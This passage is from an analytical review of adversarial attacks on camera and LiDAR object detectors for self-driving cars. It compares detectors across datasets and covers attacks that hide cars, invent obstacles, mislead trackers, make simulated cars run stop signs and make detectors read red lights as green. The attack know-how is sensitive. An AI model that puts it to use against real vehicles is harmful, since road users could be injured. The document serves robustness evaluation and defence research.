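| FCOS | 92.6% | 27.5% |

DINO lost the least under OSFD but much more than YOLOX and FCOS under ACTIVE. Its backbone was the large transformer Swin-L in one test and ResNet-50 in the other, and the FCOS models also had different backbones. The tests also used different images, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the type of attack alone. DETR and Faster R-CNN had ResNet-50 backbones in both tests and did badly in both.

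Results from full-access attacks agree somewhat better with the patch results. YOLOv4 did better than YOLOv3 both in Zheng and colleagues' patch tests and under the small perturbations that Wu and colleagues tested. Faster R-CNN resisted vanishing attacks better than YOLOv3 in Li and Shafto's experiment, and it also resisted patches better. RetinaNet is an exception, because it was nearly as hard to attack as Faster R-CNN in that experiment but scored slightly below YOLOv3 with patches.

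The whole-image comparisons did not include YOLO26 or YOLO11, so they do not show whether YOLO26's lead over YOLO11 also holds for small perturbations. An evaluator choosing between the two would need to run a full-access PGD attack on both to check.

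## How results change with the dataset

Most of the comparisons so far used COCO or VOC, whose photographs look very different from the view from a car. A detector that resists an attack on COCO may still fail on the road because the scenes differ, the detector has been retrained on driving data, or the attacker prepared the perturbation on other images.

### The datasets

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, measured the average image sizes given here for COCO, KITTI, BDD100K, nuScenes, nuImages and A2D2, using only images with people. The percentages for object size are the share of objects that cover less than 0.6% of the image. They come from *DetectorGuard* (2021), a paper on a defence against patches.

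| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Classes | Object sizes | Weather and time of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 574 × 485 | 80 | 44.5% very small | Varied, without labels |
| PASCAL VOC | At most 500 on a side | 20 | 15.2% very small | Varied, without labels |
| KITTI | 1,234 × 373 | 8, often reduced to 3 | 44.6% very small | Daytime, mostly dry |
| Cityscapes | 2,048 × 1,024 | 8 | Many distant objects | Daytime, fair weather |
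| BDD100K | 1,280 × 720 | 10 | Pedestrians often small | Day, dusk and night; clear, rain, snow and fog |
| nuScenes, nuImages | 1,600 × 900 | 10 in the nuScenes detection task | Pedestrians often small | Day and night, some rain |
| A2D2 | 1,920 × 1,208 | 14 | Pedestrians often small | Daytime; sun, cloud and rain |

COCO and VOC contain everyday photographs, and the other datasets contain driving scenes. Cityscapes has boxes for eight classes, and *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) notes that BDD100K has the same eight and two more. The extra two are traffic lights and traffic signs, so an evaluator cannot use the Cityscapes boxes to score an attack that hides a red light. BDD100K also labels images by weather and time of day, and *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of detectors under noise, uses these labels to report results by condition.

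Objects in a large image may be small once the image is resized for the detector. Scaling an A2D2 image from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide shrinks a pedestrian from 120 pixels tall to 40. A COCO photograph 574 pixels wide is slightly enlarged at the same input size.

### Three questions that papers run together

"Does robustness depend on the dataset?" can mean three different things, and each needs its own comparison.

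| Question | What the evaluator changes | What the evaluator keeps fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the same trained detector weaker on other images? | The test images | The weights, the attack method and the budget |
| Is the same architecture weaker after training on other data? | The training images | The architecture, the training recipe and the test images |
| Does a perturbation made on one dataset work on another? | The images that receive the perturbation | The perturbation and the detector |

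Suppose an attack removes 60% of a COCO-trained detector's mAP on COCO images and 70% on KITTI images, but only 50% on KITTI images when the same architecture is trained on KITTI. Switching the test images to KITTI raises the loss by 10 points, and then switching the training data to KITTI lowers it by 20. A paper that reported only the 60% and 50% figures would make KITTI look like the easier dataset, although its images made the attack more damaging to the COCO-trained detector.

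Many published comparisons change the training and test datasets together, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. Choi and Tian tested one YOLOv4 model trained on KITTI and another trained on COCO, each on its own dataset. Under the same PGD attack, the KITTI model lost about 69% of its mAP and the COCO model about 71%. These losses are similar, but the training and test images could have had opposite effects that offset each other.

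Whether a perturbation can be reused matters mainly for patches and universal perturbations, because an attacker computes an ordinary small perturbation for one image and has no reason to add it to another.

### The same detectors on everyday and driving images

*To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) comes close to isolating the effect of the test images by attacking nine COCO-trained detectors on COCO, Cityscapes and BDD100K, with full access to each detector. The attack, ASC, is meant to hide an object from the detector by changing pixels along the object's outline, with no limit on how much each pixel changes. In preliminary tests, changes near the outline affected all nine detectors more than changes inside or outside the object did.

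The table shows the share of objects that each detector still found when attacked with the fixed-outline version of ASC. Each column covers 1,000 objects. The COCO column leaves out people, because Zhang and colleagues drew more detailed outlines for them.

| Detector | COCO | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 3.5% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| YOLOX | 4.0% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
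| Faster R-CNN | 9.4% | 21.4% | 14.8% |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 9.2% | 30.5% | 18.9% |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 25.2% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| DETR | 18.8% | 22.4% | 29.6% |
| DAB-DETR | 5.3% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Deformable DETR | 2.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The ranking of the detectors is broadly the same on all three datasets. SSD, YOLOv3, YOLOX, DAB-DETR and Deformable DETR always detected fewer than 7% of the objects, and Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone always detected the most. DAB-DETR and Deformable DETR were developed later from DETR, but both were much easier to attack on every dataset.

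The percentages are harder to compare because the attacker could change up to 5% of an object's area on COCO but up to 10% on the driving datasets. Under attack, Faster R-CNN still found more than twice as many objects on Cityscapes as on COCO, so the higher limit cannot explain that difference. The Cityscapes objects may have been easier to detect, since Faster R-CNN found all of them without an attack but only 90.7% of the COCO objects.

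Changing the dataset can also widen the gap between generations without changing which one is ahead. In patch tests by Liang and colleagues, YOLO26s's lead over YOLO11s widened on Waymo's street images.

### Patches made on low-resolution photographs

Cao and colleagues studied how adversarial patches made on ordinary photographs perform on driving images. They tested 11 detectors: YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv4, YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLO11, the tiny versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RT-DETRv2. The two low-resolution datasets were INRIA Person and the COCO images with people. The seven driving datasets were two versions each of KITTI and BDD100K, plus nuScenes, nuImages and A2D2.

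These seven datasets are not independent tests. One KITTI version contains frames recorded just before the images in the other. Cao and colleagues describe the smaller BDD100K set as a subset of the larger one, and nuImages as derived from nuScenes. They also kept only images in which YOLOv3 found a person, so the test leaves out scenes that were too difficult for that model.

They computed each patch on one of the eight older detectors, using only INRIA training images, and pasted it onto the people in the test images. They compared their own attack, P³A, with T-SEA, a 2023 attack designed to transfer from a single source model.

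A patch made on low-resolution photographs may lose its pattern in a driving image. Suppose a person in an INRIA photograph is 300 pixels tall at the detector's input and carries a patch 60 pixels wide. A pedestrian in an A2D2 image may be only 40 pixels tall after scaling, which leaves 8 pixels for the patch, and the detail computed at 60 pixels blurs away. P³A accounts for this by placing half of the training photographs on a blank 1,920 by 1,920 pixel canvas, so that shrinking the canvas also shrinks the people.

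The results only partly fit this explanation. The table shows the average share of people without a correct box after the attack. It covers the seven older detectors that were not the source, and the driving columns average over all seven driving datasets.

| Source of the patch | T-SEA, INRIA | T-SEA, COCO | T-SEA, driving | P³A, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 53.4% | 52.2% | 40.0% | 52.7% |
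| YOLOv3 | 39.5% | 47.0% | 46.2% | 52.9% |
| YOLOv5 | 40.6% | 42.8% | 42.2% | 49.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.5% | 37.6% | 42.0% | 54.7% |
| SSD | 33.1% | 38.6% | 54.4% | 60.5% |

Cao and colleagues write that patches trained on low-resolution data perform poorly on high-resolution driving images. Among the T-SEA patches, this is clearly true only of the one made on YOLOv2. The patches made on the other seven models, including the three tiny or older models left out of the table, performed better on driving images than on INRIA.

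Small pedestrians are also easier for detectors to miss, which probably works against the first effect. Covering part of a small pedestrian may be enough to hide them even when the pattern has blurred away. Cao and colleagues tested patches of random noise, which show how much of the success comes from covering the person. These patches succeeded 12% to 20% of the time, depending on the detector, but the results are reported only as averages over the datasets.

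Image resolution does not explain the differences between driving datasets either. With every source detector, T-SEA had its lowest success rates on KITTI, whose images have the fewest pixels of the four datasets, and its next lowest on A2D2, whose images have the most. Its success rates were higher on BDD100K and nuScenes, whose resolutions lie in between.

P³A did better than T-SEA on driving images from every source, by 2.5 to 12.8 points on average. It differs from T-SEA in both its loss and its padding, so the gain could come from either change or both. In a separate test that varied only how often photographs were padded, attack success generally rose as more were padded, though it fluctuated when nearly all of them were. This test is better evidence that the size of people in the training images matters.

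### Why the main success measure does not travel between datasets

Cao and colleagues prefer a stricter measure, the practical attack success rate (PASR). A person counts as hidden only if no returned box overlaps them at all, on the assumption that a car would still brake for a badly placed box. The attack succeeds on an image if it hides at least one person.

Counting an image as a success when at least one person vanishes makes crowded datasets look more vulnerable. If each person has a 20% chance of vanishing, independently of the others, an image with one person counts as a success 20% of the time, and an image with five people does so 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The T-SEA patch made on Faster R-CNN had a PASR of 17.6% on INRIA and 45.9% on the driving datasets, but some of that increase may come from the number of people per image. A rate per person, with the same strict rule about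 overlap, would avoid the problem.

For all 16 patches in the study (two attacks and eight sources), the per-person success rate was lowest on YOLOv4, higher on YOLOv8 and highest on YOLO11. With the P³A patch made on Faster R-CNN, the rates were 31.8%, 38.4% and 47.9%. Newer YOLO versions were therefore not harder to attack with these patches. However, the study averages each detector's results over datasets and each dataset's results over detectors, so a reader cannot check whether YOLOv4 also had the lowest rate on KITTI or A2D2 alone.

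The performance of defences also depended on the dataset. NAPGuard, a defence that detects adversarial patches, had an average precision of 99.5% on INRIA, which was used in its training, but between 42.9% and 58.2% on four driving datasets.

### The same YOLO versions trained on different data

The most complete comparison of detector versions across training datasets uses images of ships. In *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on three maritime datasets and on every combination of them. The six models and seven training sets gave 42 trained detectors. ABOships-PLUS has mostly small and medium-sized objects, SeaShips has mostly large ones, and SMD-Plus has a more even mix.

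Manasut and colleagues then used each of the 42 detectors as a source to attack all 42, including itself, for a total of 1,764 attacks. They used the source to compute perturbations for the target's own validation images, with TOG's fabrication attack at ε = 8 and ten steps. They merged all vessel types into one class, so differences in class lists could not affect the results.

They used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the results and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. When the test showed a difference, they compared pairs of groups with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test and corrected for the number of comparisons. The table gives their main results, with percentages showing the average relative drop in the target's mAP50.

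| Comparison of source models | All attacks or those with shared training data | Attacks without shared training data |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO version | With shared data: YOLOv3 10.1%, YOLOv5 12.8%, YOLOv8 12.7%; differences significant | No significant difference (p = 0.76) |
| Amount of training data | All attacks: one dataset 9.4%, three datasets 11.2%; significant (p = 0.03) | One or two datasets: no significant difference (p = 0.22) |
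| Choice of a single training dataset | All attacks: ABOships-PLUS 13.5%, SMD-Plus 9.1%, SeaShips 5.7%; differences significant | ABOships-PLUS 2.2%, SMD-Plus 7.4%, SeaShips 6.4%; differences significant |

Shared training data affected transfer more than the YOLO version did. Judging by the averages for YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, their attacks removed only 5% to 6% of the target's mAP when source and target had no training data in common. Models trained on ABOships-PLUS were the best sources overall, but the worst once Manasut and colleagues excluded attacks with shared data. Perturbations made on one COCO-trained detector and tested on another are therefore likely to transfer better than an attacker's perturbations would to a detector trained on a manufacturer's private dataset.

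The p-values are probably too small. The tests assume that the results are independent, but each trained detector is the source in 42 attacks and the target in 42, so one unusual detector can influence many results. Training each combination of YOLO version and dataset several times would show whether the differences come from the version and dataset or from particular sets of weights.

Manasut and colleagues compare the detector versions mainly as sources of attacks, which doesn't measure how well each version resists them. Among the attacked detectors, they observe that those trained and tested on data that included SMD-Plus lost the least performance, while those trained and tested on data that included ABOships-PLUS lost more. They attribute the losses on ABOships-PLUS to small ships that blend into the background. However, each detector was tested on images from its own datasets, so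 the results don't separate the effect of the training images from that of the test images.

None of these images shows a road. Detectors may rely on different features for open water, ship shapes and reflections than for traffic, so the percentages should not be included in a comparison of driving results. The design is still worth repeating with KITTI, BDD100K and nuScenes, preferably with every trained detector tested on all three.

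### Denser measurements from LiDAR

Cars may also carry LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) tests whether denser clouds make detectors more robust. It uses two datasets, nuScenes, recorded with 32 laser beams, and Waymo, recorded with 64. It tests two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, and two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D.

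The five attacks added points, removed points, moved points, distorted the detector's features, or searched for a perturbation without access to the weights. Moving points on nuScenes cut CenterPoint's average precision for cars by 65.5%, FocalFormer3D's by 38.9%, PillarNeSt's by 20.2%, and PointPillars' by 10.0%. The detectors that scored best on clean data were therefore not the most robust. PointPillars, which lost the least, was the least accurate on clean nuScenes data.

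Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that point density and robustness are largely unrelated. Waymo's denser point clouds did not protect CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D when the attacker moved points or distorted features. A dense object gives the attacker more points to move, and small shifts of many points can change the object's shape without changing the number of points.

When individual objects were compared, robustness improved with density for most combinations of detector and attack, but for a few, density made no difference or denser objects were easier to attack. Density therefore seems to help against many attacks, but it does not guarantee protection, especially when the attacker moves points. The comparison between nuScenes and Waymo cannot show whether density improves robustness, because the sensors, scenes and trained weights all differ.

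This result shows that a cleaner or more detailed input does not necessarily make an attack harder. It is weak evidence about image resolution, though, because camera pixels are not equivalent to LiDAR points.

### Which properties of a dataset matter

Object size is the best-supported explanation for why results change with the dataset. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the extra loss of mAP on small objects was 10% to 20% for older detectors, including Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and smaller for newer ones such as RTMDet and Grounding DINO.

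A dataset's mix of object sizes can change an attack's average success rate, even if the detector is equally robust across datasets for objects of the same size. If an attack hides 50% of very small objects and 30% of the rest in both VOC and KITTI, it hides 33% of all objects in VOC, where 15.2% are very small, and 39% in KITTI, where 44.6% are. Reporting results by object size would remove this difference.

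The evidence that resolution affects results is weaker. The padding test suggests that a patch should match the size at which people will appear, but padding changes their size in the image without changing how much detail the camera captured. To isolate resolution, an evaluator could reduce the detail of the same driving images in steps, scale them all to the same input size and repeat the attack.

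The evidence on class balance comes from image classification. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* that unbalanced training data harmed both ordinary accuracy and robustness. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports that errors on rare classes increase as the imbalance grows, with and without an attack. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) improved robustness, particularly for rare classes, by adjusting the strength of the training perturbations for each class. A detector trained on thousands of cars and few motorcycles would plausibly be easier to attack on motorcycles, but these experiments did not test detectors. The maritime study could not test this either, because it had only one class.

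Image quality may explain the differences between datasets, but none of these comparisons tested this by varying sharpness, compression or camera noise while keeping the scenes the same. Earlier patch tests found weaker effects in bright light and, for several attacks on YOLOv7, in bad weather or darkness, but these conditions also change how visible the patch is. A simple first test would be to save one set of driving images at several compression levels before computing the attack.

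## Attacks aimed at a driving situation

The comparisons so far are mostly based on a detector's bounding boxes. In a scenario-targeted attack, the important result is how a wrong box affects the driving. The table gives four examples.

| What the detector reports | Kind of error | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| A red light as green | Wrong label | Drive into the junction |
| No car ahead | Missing object | Hit the car |
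| The car ahead in the next lane | Misplaced box | Speed up, or change lanes at the wrong moment |
| An obstacle on an empty road | False object | Brake hard for no reason |

These attacks have no standard name. Papers also call them creation attacks (for false objects), hijacking attacks, move-in and move-out attacks, specific attacks and system-driven attacks. Some papers use only the general term for the error, such as mislabelling. Searching under a single name will therefore miss most earlier results.

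These attacks use losses similar to those of other targeted attacks. They differ mainly in what counts as success, which can be a wrong box, a wrong track or a wrong action by the car.

### A car that vanishes or changes lane

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, computed patches that make a detector miss a car ahead or place it in the wrong lane. They used 1,096 frames from D²-City, a dataset of dashcam videos from five cities, and had full access to four detectors. The patches existed only in the digital images.

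An attack counted as a success only if the patches covered less than a set share of the car's area. That limit differed between detectors, so the success rates do not show which detector is more robust. The average patch area the attack needed is a better measure.

| Detector | Vanishing: success rate (area limit) | Vanishing: area needed | Wrong lane: success rate (area limit) | Wrong lane: area needed |
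|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 63.5% (5%) | 4.7% | 69.0% (9%) | 8.0% |
| Mask R-CNN | 62.2% (5%) | 4.7% | 58.7% (8%) | 7.9% |
| SSD | 69.6% (4%) | 3.9% | 62.7% (8%) | 7.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 63.5% (3%) | 2.8% | 63.5% (12%) | 11.7% |

Of the detectors tested, YOLOv3 required the smallest patches to hide a car but the largest to shift one. Zhu and colleagues write that two-stage detectors also need more patch area than one-stage detectors in the other tasks, but the wrong-lane figures contradict this. The ranking of detectors can therefore depend on the driving situation the attacker targets.

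Both success criteria are still based on the detector's boxes. A car counts as vanished if no box labelled "car" overlaps it. In one example image, SSD labels the car as a person, which counts as a success even though a driving system would presumably brake for a person too.

A car counts as shifted if no "car" box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. If the true box is 100 pixels wide, a predicted box of the same size meets this criterion when it is 34 pixels to the side, because the IoU is 66/134, or 0.49. For a car 1.8 metres wide, that is about 60 centimetres, which would leave most of the car in its own lane if the lane is 3.5 metres wide. A box that shrinks enough without moving also counts. A criterion based on the driving situation would require the predicted box to leave the lane, or the detector to find no obstacles of any class on the road ahead.

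### An obstacle that is not there

A false obstacle matters only if it appears on the road, so its position in metres, which 3D detectors estimate, is more important than its position in the image. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) attacked six versions of three 3D detectors that combine the views of several cameras into a map of the car's surroundings. In their attack, AdvRoad, a picture on the road surface looks much like asphalt but makes the detector report a vehicle. An attempt succeeds if the detector reports an object within 2 metres of the picture's centre.

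The evaluation made 2,000 attempts on each detector with digitally altered nuScenes images, and compared the attack with a random pattern and a flat picture of a real vehicle. With nothing on the road, the detectors reported an object at the chosen spot in 1.2% to 1.5% of attempts.

| Detector and backbone | Random pattern | Picture of a vehicle | AdvRoad | AdvRoad, within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
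| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% | 23.3% |
| BEVDet, Swin-T | 1.7% | 25.7% | 60.2% | 28.8% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 17.7% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-T | 1.4% | 23.4% | 39.1% | 15.7% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 8.2% |
| BEVFormer, Swin-T | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 8.9% |

Against BEVDet4D with a ResNet-50 backbone, AdvRoad's success rate was only four percentage points higher than that of an ordinary picture of a vehicle. Much of that detector's weakness therefore comes from mistaking flat pictures for solid objects, which an attacker can exploit without a crafted pattern. The ordinary picture rarely fooled BEVFormer with the same backbone, but AdvRoad raised that detector's error rate to 44.5%.

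Success within 2 metres is probably more relevant to driving than success within half a metre, because a car would brake for an obstacle that is slightly out of place. However, an object 2 metres to one side may lie outside the car's path. The confidence threshold was low, at 0.1, and each attempt used a single frame. Wang and colleagues point out that a driving system is likely to treat an object that appears in only one or two frames as sensor noise. These rates therefore do not measure how often a car would brake.

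### Whether the false object is in the way

One way to connect boxes to driving is to give them to a motion planner, the software that chooses the car's route. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with two 3D detectors that use a pair of cameras, Stereo R-CNN and DSGN. In each of 600 KITTI scenes, the planner had to keep its lane, change to the left lane or change to the right. They then checked the planned route for collisions with the real objects:

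$$\text{safe driving rate} = \text{share of scenes with a route} \times (1 - \text{collision rate})$$

Small perturbations of the whole image ruined detection but barely affected the safe driving rate. A single PGD step cut DSGN's average precision on easy objects from 70.9% to 22.0%, and three steps brought it close to zero. Three steps lowered the safe driving rate by at most 1.5 points. Most of the false objects appeared beside the road, where the car did not need to go.

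Patches had the opposite effect on Stereo R-CNN. They lowered its average precision by less than nine points but its safe driving rate by up to 41 points. Zhang and colleagues put the patches either at a random position or in the part of the image showing where the car was about to drive. The table shows the safe driving rates.

| Detector and manoeuvre | No attack | Random position | Position fitted to the manoeuvre |
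|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo R-CNN, left | 87.0% | 68.9% | 81.9% |
| Stereo R-CNN, keep lane | 95.3% | 80.1% | 54.7% |
| Stereo R-CNN, right | 82.1% | 65.9% | 71.2% |
| DSGN, left | 87.7% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| DSGN, keep lane | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| DSGN, right | 83.0% | 82.6% | 83.0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the fitted attack as the stronger one, but for Stereo R-CNN it did more harm only when the car kept its lane. Random positioning did more harm during lane changes. In a separate breakdown of the random attacks, the safe driving rate was 74.4% when the patch lay in the car's direction of travel and 90.1% when it did not. The three random-position results in the table average 71.6%, which is lower than both rates, so the two sets of figures are hard to reconcile.

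An unsafe result here rarely means a crash. With the fitted attack on Stereo R-CNN during lane keeping, the planner found no route in 42.5% of scenes and planned a collision in about 2.7%. A car without a route might stop, which is dangerous on a fast road but much less so in a quiet street. The tested system also had no tracker, which could have discarded a false object after a few frames.

### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

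A tracker can keep a brief detection error from reaching the planner. It typically starts a track after the detector finds an object in several consecutive frames, and deletes the track only after a set number of consecutive misses. If an attack has an independent 90% chance of hiding an object in each frame, the chance of six misses in a row is 0.9⁶, or 53%, and the chance of forty in a row is 1.5%.

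Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published stop-sign attacks survive this step. They printed signs for five combinations of attack and detector, filmed these and an ordinary sign from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found them in nine distance ranges. They then ran a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from the driving system Baidu Apollo and a controller from OpenPilot. The simulator randomly deleted detections of the sign to match the detection rates measured on film.

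On average, the detectors missed the attacked signs in about 45% of frames. The car still stopped at the line in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs for each combination and speed. (A later table leaves out YOLOv2 above 25 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph because it includes only cases where the car also stops without an attack. The zero is therefore most reliable for the remaining cases.)

The 45% overstates what the attacks achieved, because the detectors also missed the ordinary sign when it was far away. The middle column below is calculated from the measured detection rates, with equal weight for each distance range.

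| Detector and attack | Ordinary sign missed | Attacked sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 66.4% | 71.2% |
| YOLOv3, SIB | 44.5% | 53.1% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 0% | 5.2% |

The average for the ordinary sign is 36%, so the attacks added only about nine points. YOLOv2 never found the ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, yet every miss of the attacked sign at those distances counted as a success for the attack. The result on Faster R-CNN may be weak because Wang and colleagues used sign images that the attack's designers had made for a different set of Faster R-CNN weights, which effectively made this a transfer attack.

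Whether the car stops depends on what happens before it reaches its braking distance:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and a hard deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, *d* is 15 metres. Between 20 and 25 metres from the sign, the SIB attack lowered YOLOv3's detection rate from 80.1% to 38.2%. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 detected the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames. A camera that takes 20 frames a second records about seven frames over those five metres. If the tracker deletes an object after six misses in a row, the chance that any given six frames are all misses is less than one in a million. The car would therefore have detected the sign in time, although the attack worked well further away.

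This calculation treats the frames as independent, as the simulator did. Real misses tend to occur in several frames in a row because successive frames look alike, so the simulation may have made it too hard for an attack to remove the track.

The result also depends on hard braking. At a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 35 mph needs 36 metres to stop instead of 20. The original attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in 96.1% of frames at distances of 30 to 35 metres, but in only 11.8% at 20 to 25 metres. The car always stopped with hard braking, but with gentle braking it ran the stop sign in 20% of runs using Apollo's tracking settings and in 50% using those of Autoware, another open driving system.

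### Attacks designed for the whole system

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the stretch of road where a missed sign can still affect whether the car stops, accounting for how the sign's size in the image changes as the car approaches. The table compares the original and redesigned attacks.

| Detector | Success over all distances | Success in the stretch that matters | Violations after the redesign |
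|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2%, then 87.8% | 33.1%, then 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3%, then 70.4% | 33.8%, then 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0%, then 62.3% | 26.6%, then 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

The original attack on YOLOv2 had an overall success rate of 71.2% and caused no violations. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 had a lower overall rate, 62.3%, and made the car run the sign in every run at 35 mph. An overall rate cannot predict the outcome if it gives as much weight to frames taken at 45 metres as to those taken just before the car has to brake. (The 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 mph required a further change to the attack. Each violation rate comes from only ten runs, so a difference of 10 or 20 points may be due to chance.)

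Unlike the original stop-sign attacks, a published attack that prints a pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt worked without redesign in the same simulator. Wang and colleagues found that it caused collisions in 47% of runs on average. Across the three speeds, the collision rate was 73% with YOLOv2, 43% with YOLOv3 and 23% with YOLOv5, so the newer versions appeared much safer. After the redesign, the rates were 83%, 83% and 80%. Most of the newer versions' apparent advantage had come from the original attack being poorly suited to the task.

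### Misleading the tracker

A tracker designed to filter out brief detection errors can also prolong them. If the detector reports a car slightly to one side of its true position, the tracker may estimate that the car is moving that way. If the car's real box then disappears for a few frames, the tracker keeps moving the track in that direction. By the time the detector recovers, the track may be too far from the real car for the tracker to match them.

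Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this weakness for two attacks in *ControlLoc*. A move-out attack makes a car ahead seem to leave the road, so the vehicle behind may hit it. A move-in attack makes a car beside the road seem to enter the lane, so the vehicle may make an emergency stop. The researchers combined four detectors with four trackers and tested the attacks on clips from BDD and KITTI. The attacker had full access to the detector and knew how the tracker matches boxes to tracks. An attack succeeds if, at the end, the tracker can no longer match the real car's box to any existing track.

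| Detector | Move-in | Move-out | Failures in 160 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| YOLOv5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Apollo's detector | 96.3% | 98.8% | 4 |
| YOLOX | 98.8% | 91.3% | 8 |

The average success rate was 98.1%, and successful attacks took 2.8 frames on average. Ma and colleagues suggest that YOLOX resisted slightly better because it has no anchor boxes. The evidence for this is thin, because they used the same clips with all four trackers. In the move-out test on BDD, the attack on YOLOX failed exactly once in ten attempts with each tracker, so a single difficult clip could account for half of all the failures against YOLOX.

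In filmed tests with a real vehicle, the attack succeeded against Apollo's detector and tracker in 79% of attempts. Ma and colleagues then put the false movements they had measured into a simulation of the whole Apollo system. The detailed results give success rates of 72.1% for collisions and 82.9% for unnecessary stops, but the abstract gives 72.5% and 96.3%, so the rate of unnecessary stops is uncertain. Neither outcome occurred without an attack.

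Speed affected the two goals differently, even though the tracker was equally wrong in both cases. A slow vehicle was less likely to hit the car ahead, because the false movement could wear off before the vehicle reached it. When a car seemed to be moving into its lane, a fast vehicle was less likely to stop because it could pass before the false track got there.

### A red light read as green

*Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) makes detectors mislabel traffic lights, because checking a light's position does not reveal this error. If an attack hid a light, a stored map would show that it was missing, and if an attack added false lights, they would appear in implausible places. A mislabelled light is still where it should be.

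One study attacked YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 models trained on four traffic-light datasets, using patches meant to work on many images, and found YOLOv7 slightly more vulnerable. It reported no success rates by detector, so the size of the difference is unknown. It attributed YOLOv8's advantage to better training techniques but did not test this separately.

The models trained on BSTLD were the easiest to attack. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest this is because BSTLD has only 4 classes, while the other datasets have 7 to 20. BSTLD also has the smallest traffic lights, averaging 11 by 23 pixels, which could be another cause. However, when an image contained several lights, the attack worked better on the larger ones, which is evidence against small size being a cause.

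Printing the patch could change the kind of error it caused. In a test with a mobile traffic light, one version made the detector classify a red light as green in digital images, but the printed copy only hid the red light from the detector. A box-level count might treat both as successes, although a car can respond cautiously when it detects no light where its map shows one.

The last test used a self-driving research vehicle on a closed site. Its software combined YOLOv8 detections from several cameras with earlier frames and a detailed map, which stopped several forms of the attack. The software filtered out false traffic lights and treated the state of hidden ones as unknown. At junctions with several relevant lights, attacking one had no effect because the software relied on the others.

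At junctions with a single light, the result depended on the weather and the distance to the light. Under a bright sky, the patch lowered the software's confidence a little but did not change the colour it reported. Under cloud, the software sometimes reported red as green, and the vehicle then continued at its current speed. Closer to the light, the reported colour flickered between red and green, and the vehicle alternated between driving on and braking fully. Within 2 metres, the software always recognised the red light, but the vehicle halted beyond the stop line.

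Pavlitska and colleagues show that a targeted attack on a detector can make a complete driving system run a red light. They do not report how many drives they made or in how many the system ran the light, so the test does not show how often this would happen.

### When a detector's success rate predicts a driving error

The success rate is most informative when it covers only the frames in which the car can still respond. For a stop sign, these run from when the detector first finds the sign to when the car must brake. The research vehicle at the traffic light recovered the right answer too late, after that point. An evaluator who records the distance for each frame can calculate, without a simulator, the success rate and the longest run of missed frames within this stretch.

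A detector's accuracy without an attack also affects the distance over which an attack must work. Between 25 and 30 metres, YOLOv5 found the unattacked stop sign in 89.4% of frames and YOLOv3 in 11.8%, so an attack on YOLOv5 must work over a longer distance to prevent the tracker from registering the sign. A newer detector can make a car safer in this way even if it is just as easy to fool in any single frame.

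Other sources of information can correct an attacked detection only if they cover the same fact. A map can show where a traffic light should be, but not whether it is red. Radar and LiDAR measure distance, so they could reveal a car the detector missed or show that an obstacle is only a flat picture, but they cannot read the colour of a traffic light. Zhang and colleagues left combining cameras with LiDAR to later work. The detector's errors matter most at a junction with one light and no radio signal from it, because the camera may be the only source for the colour.

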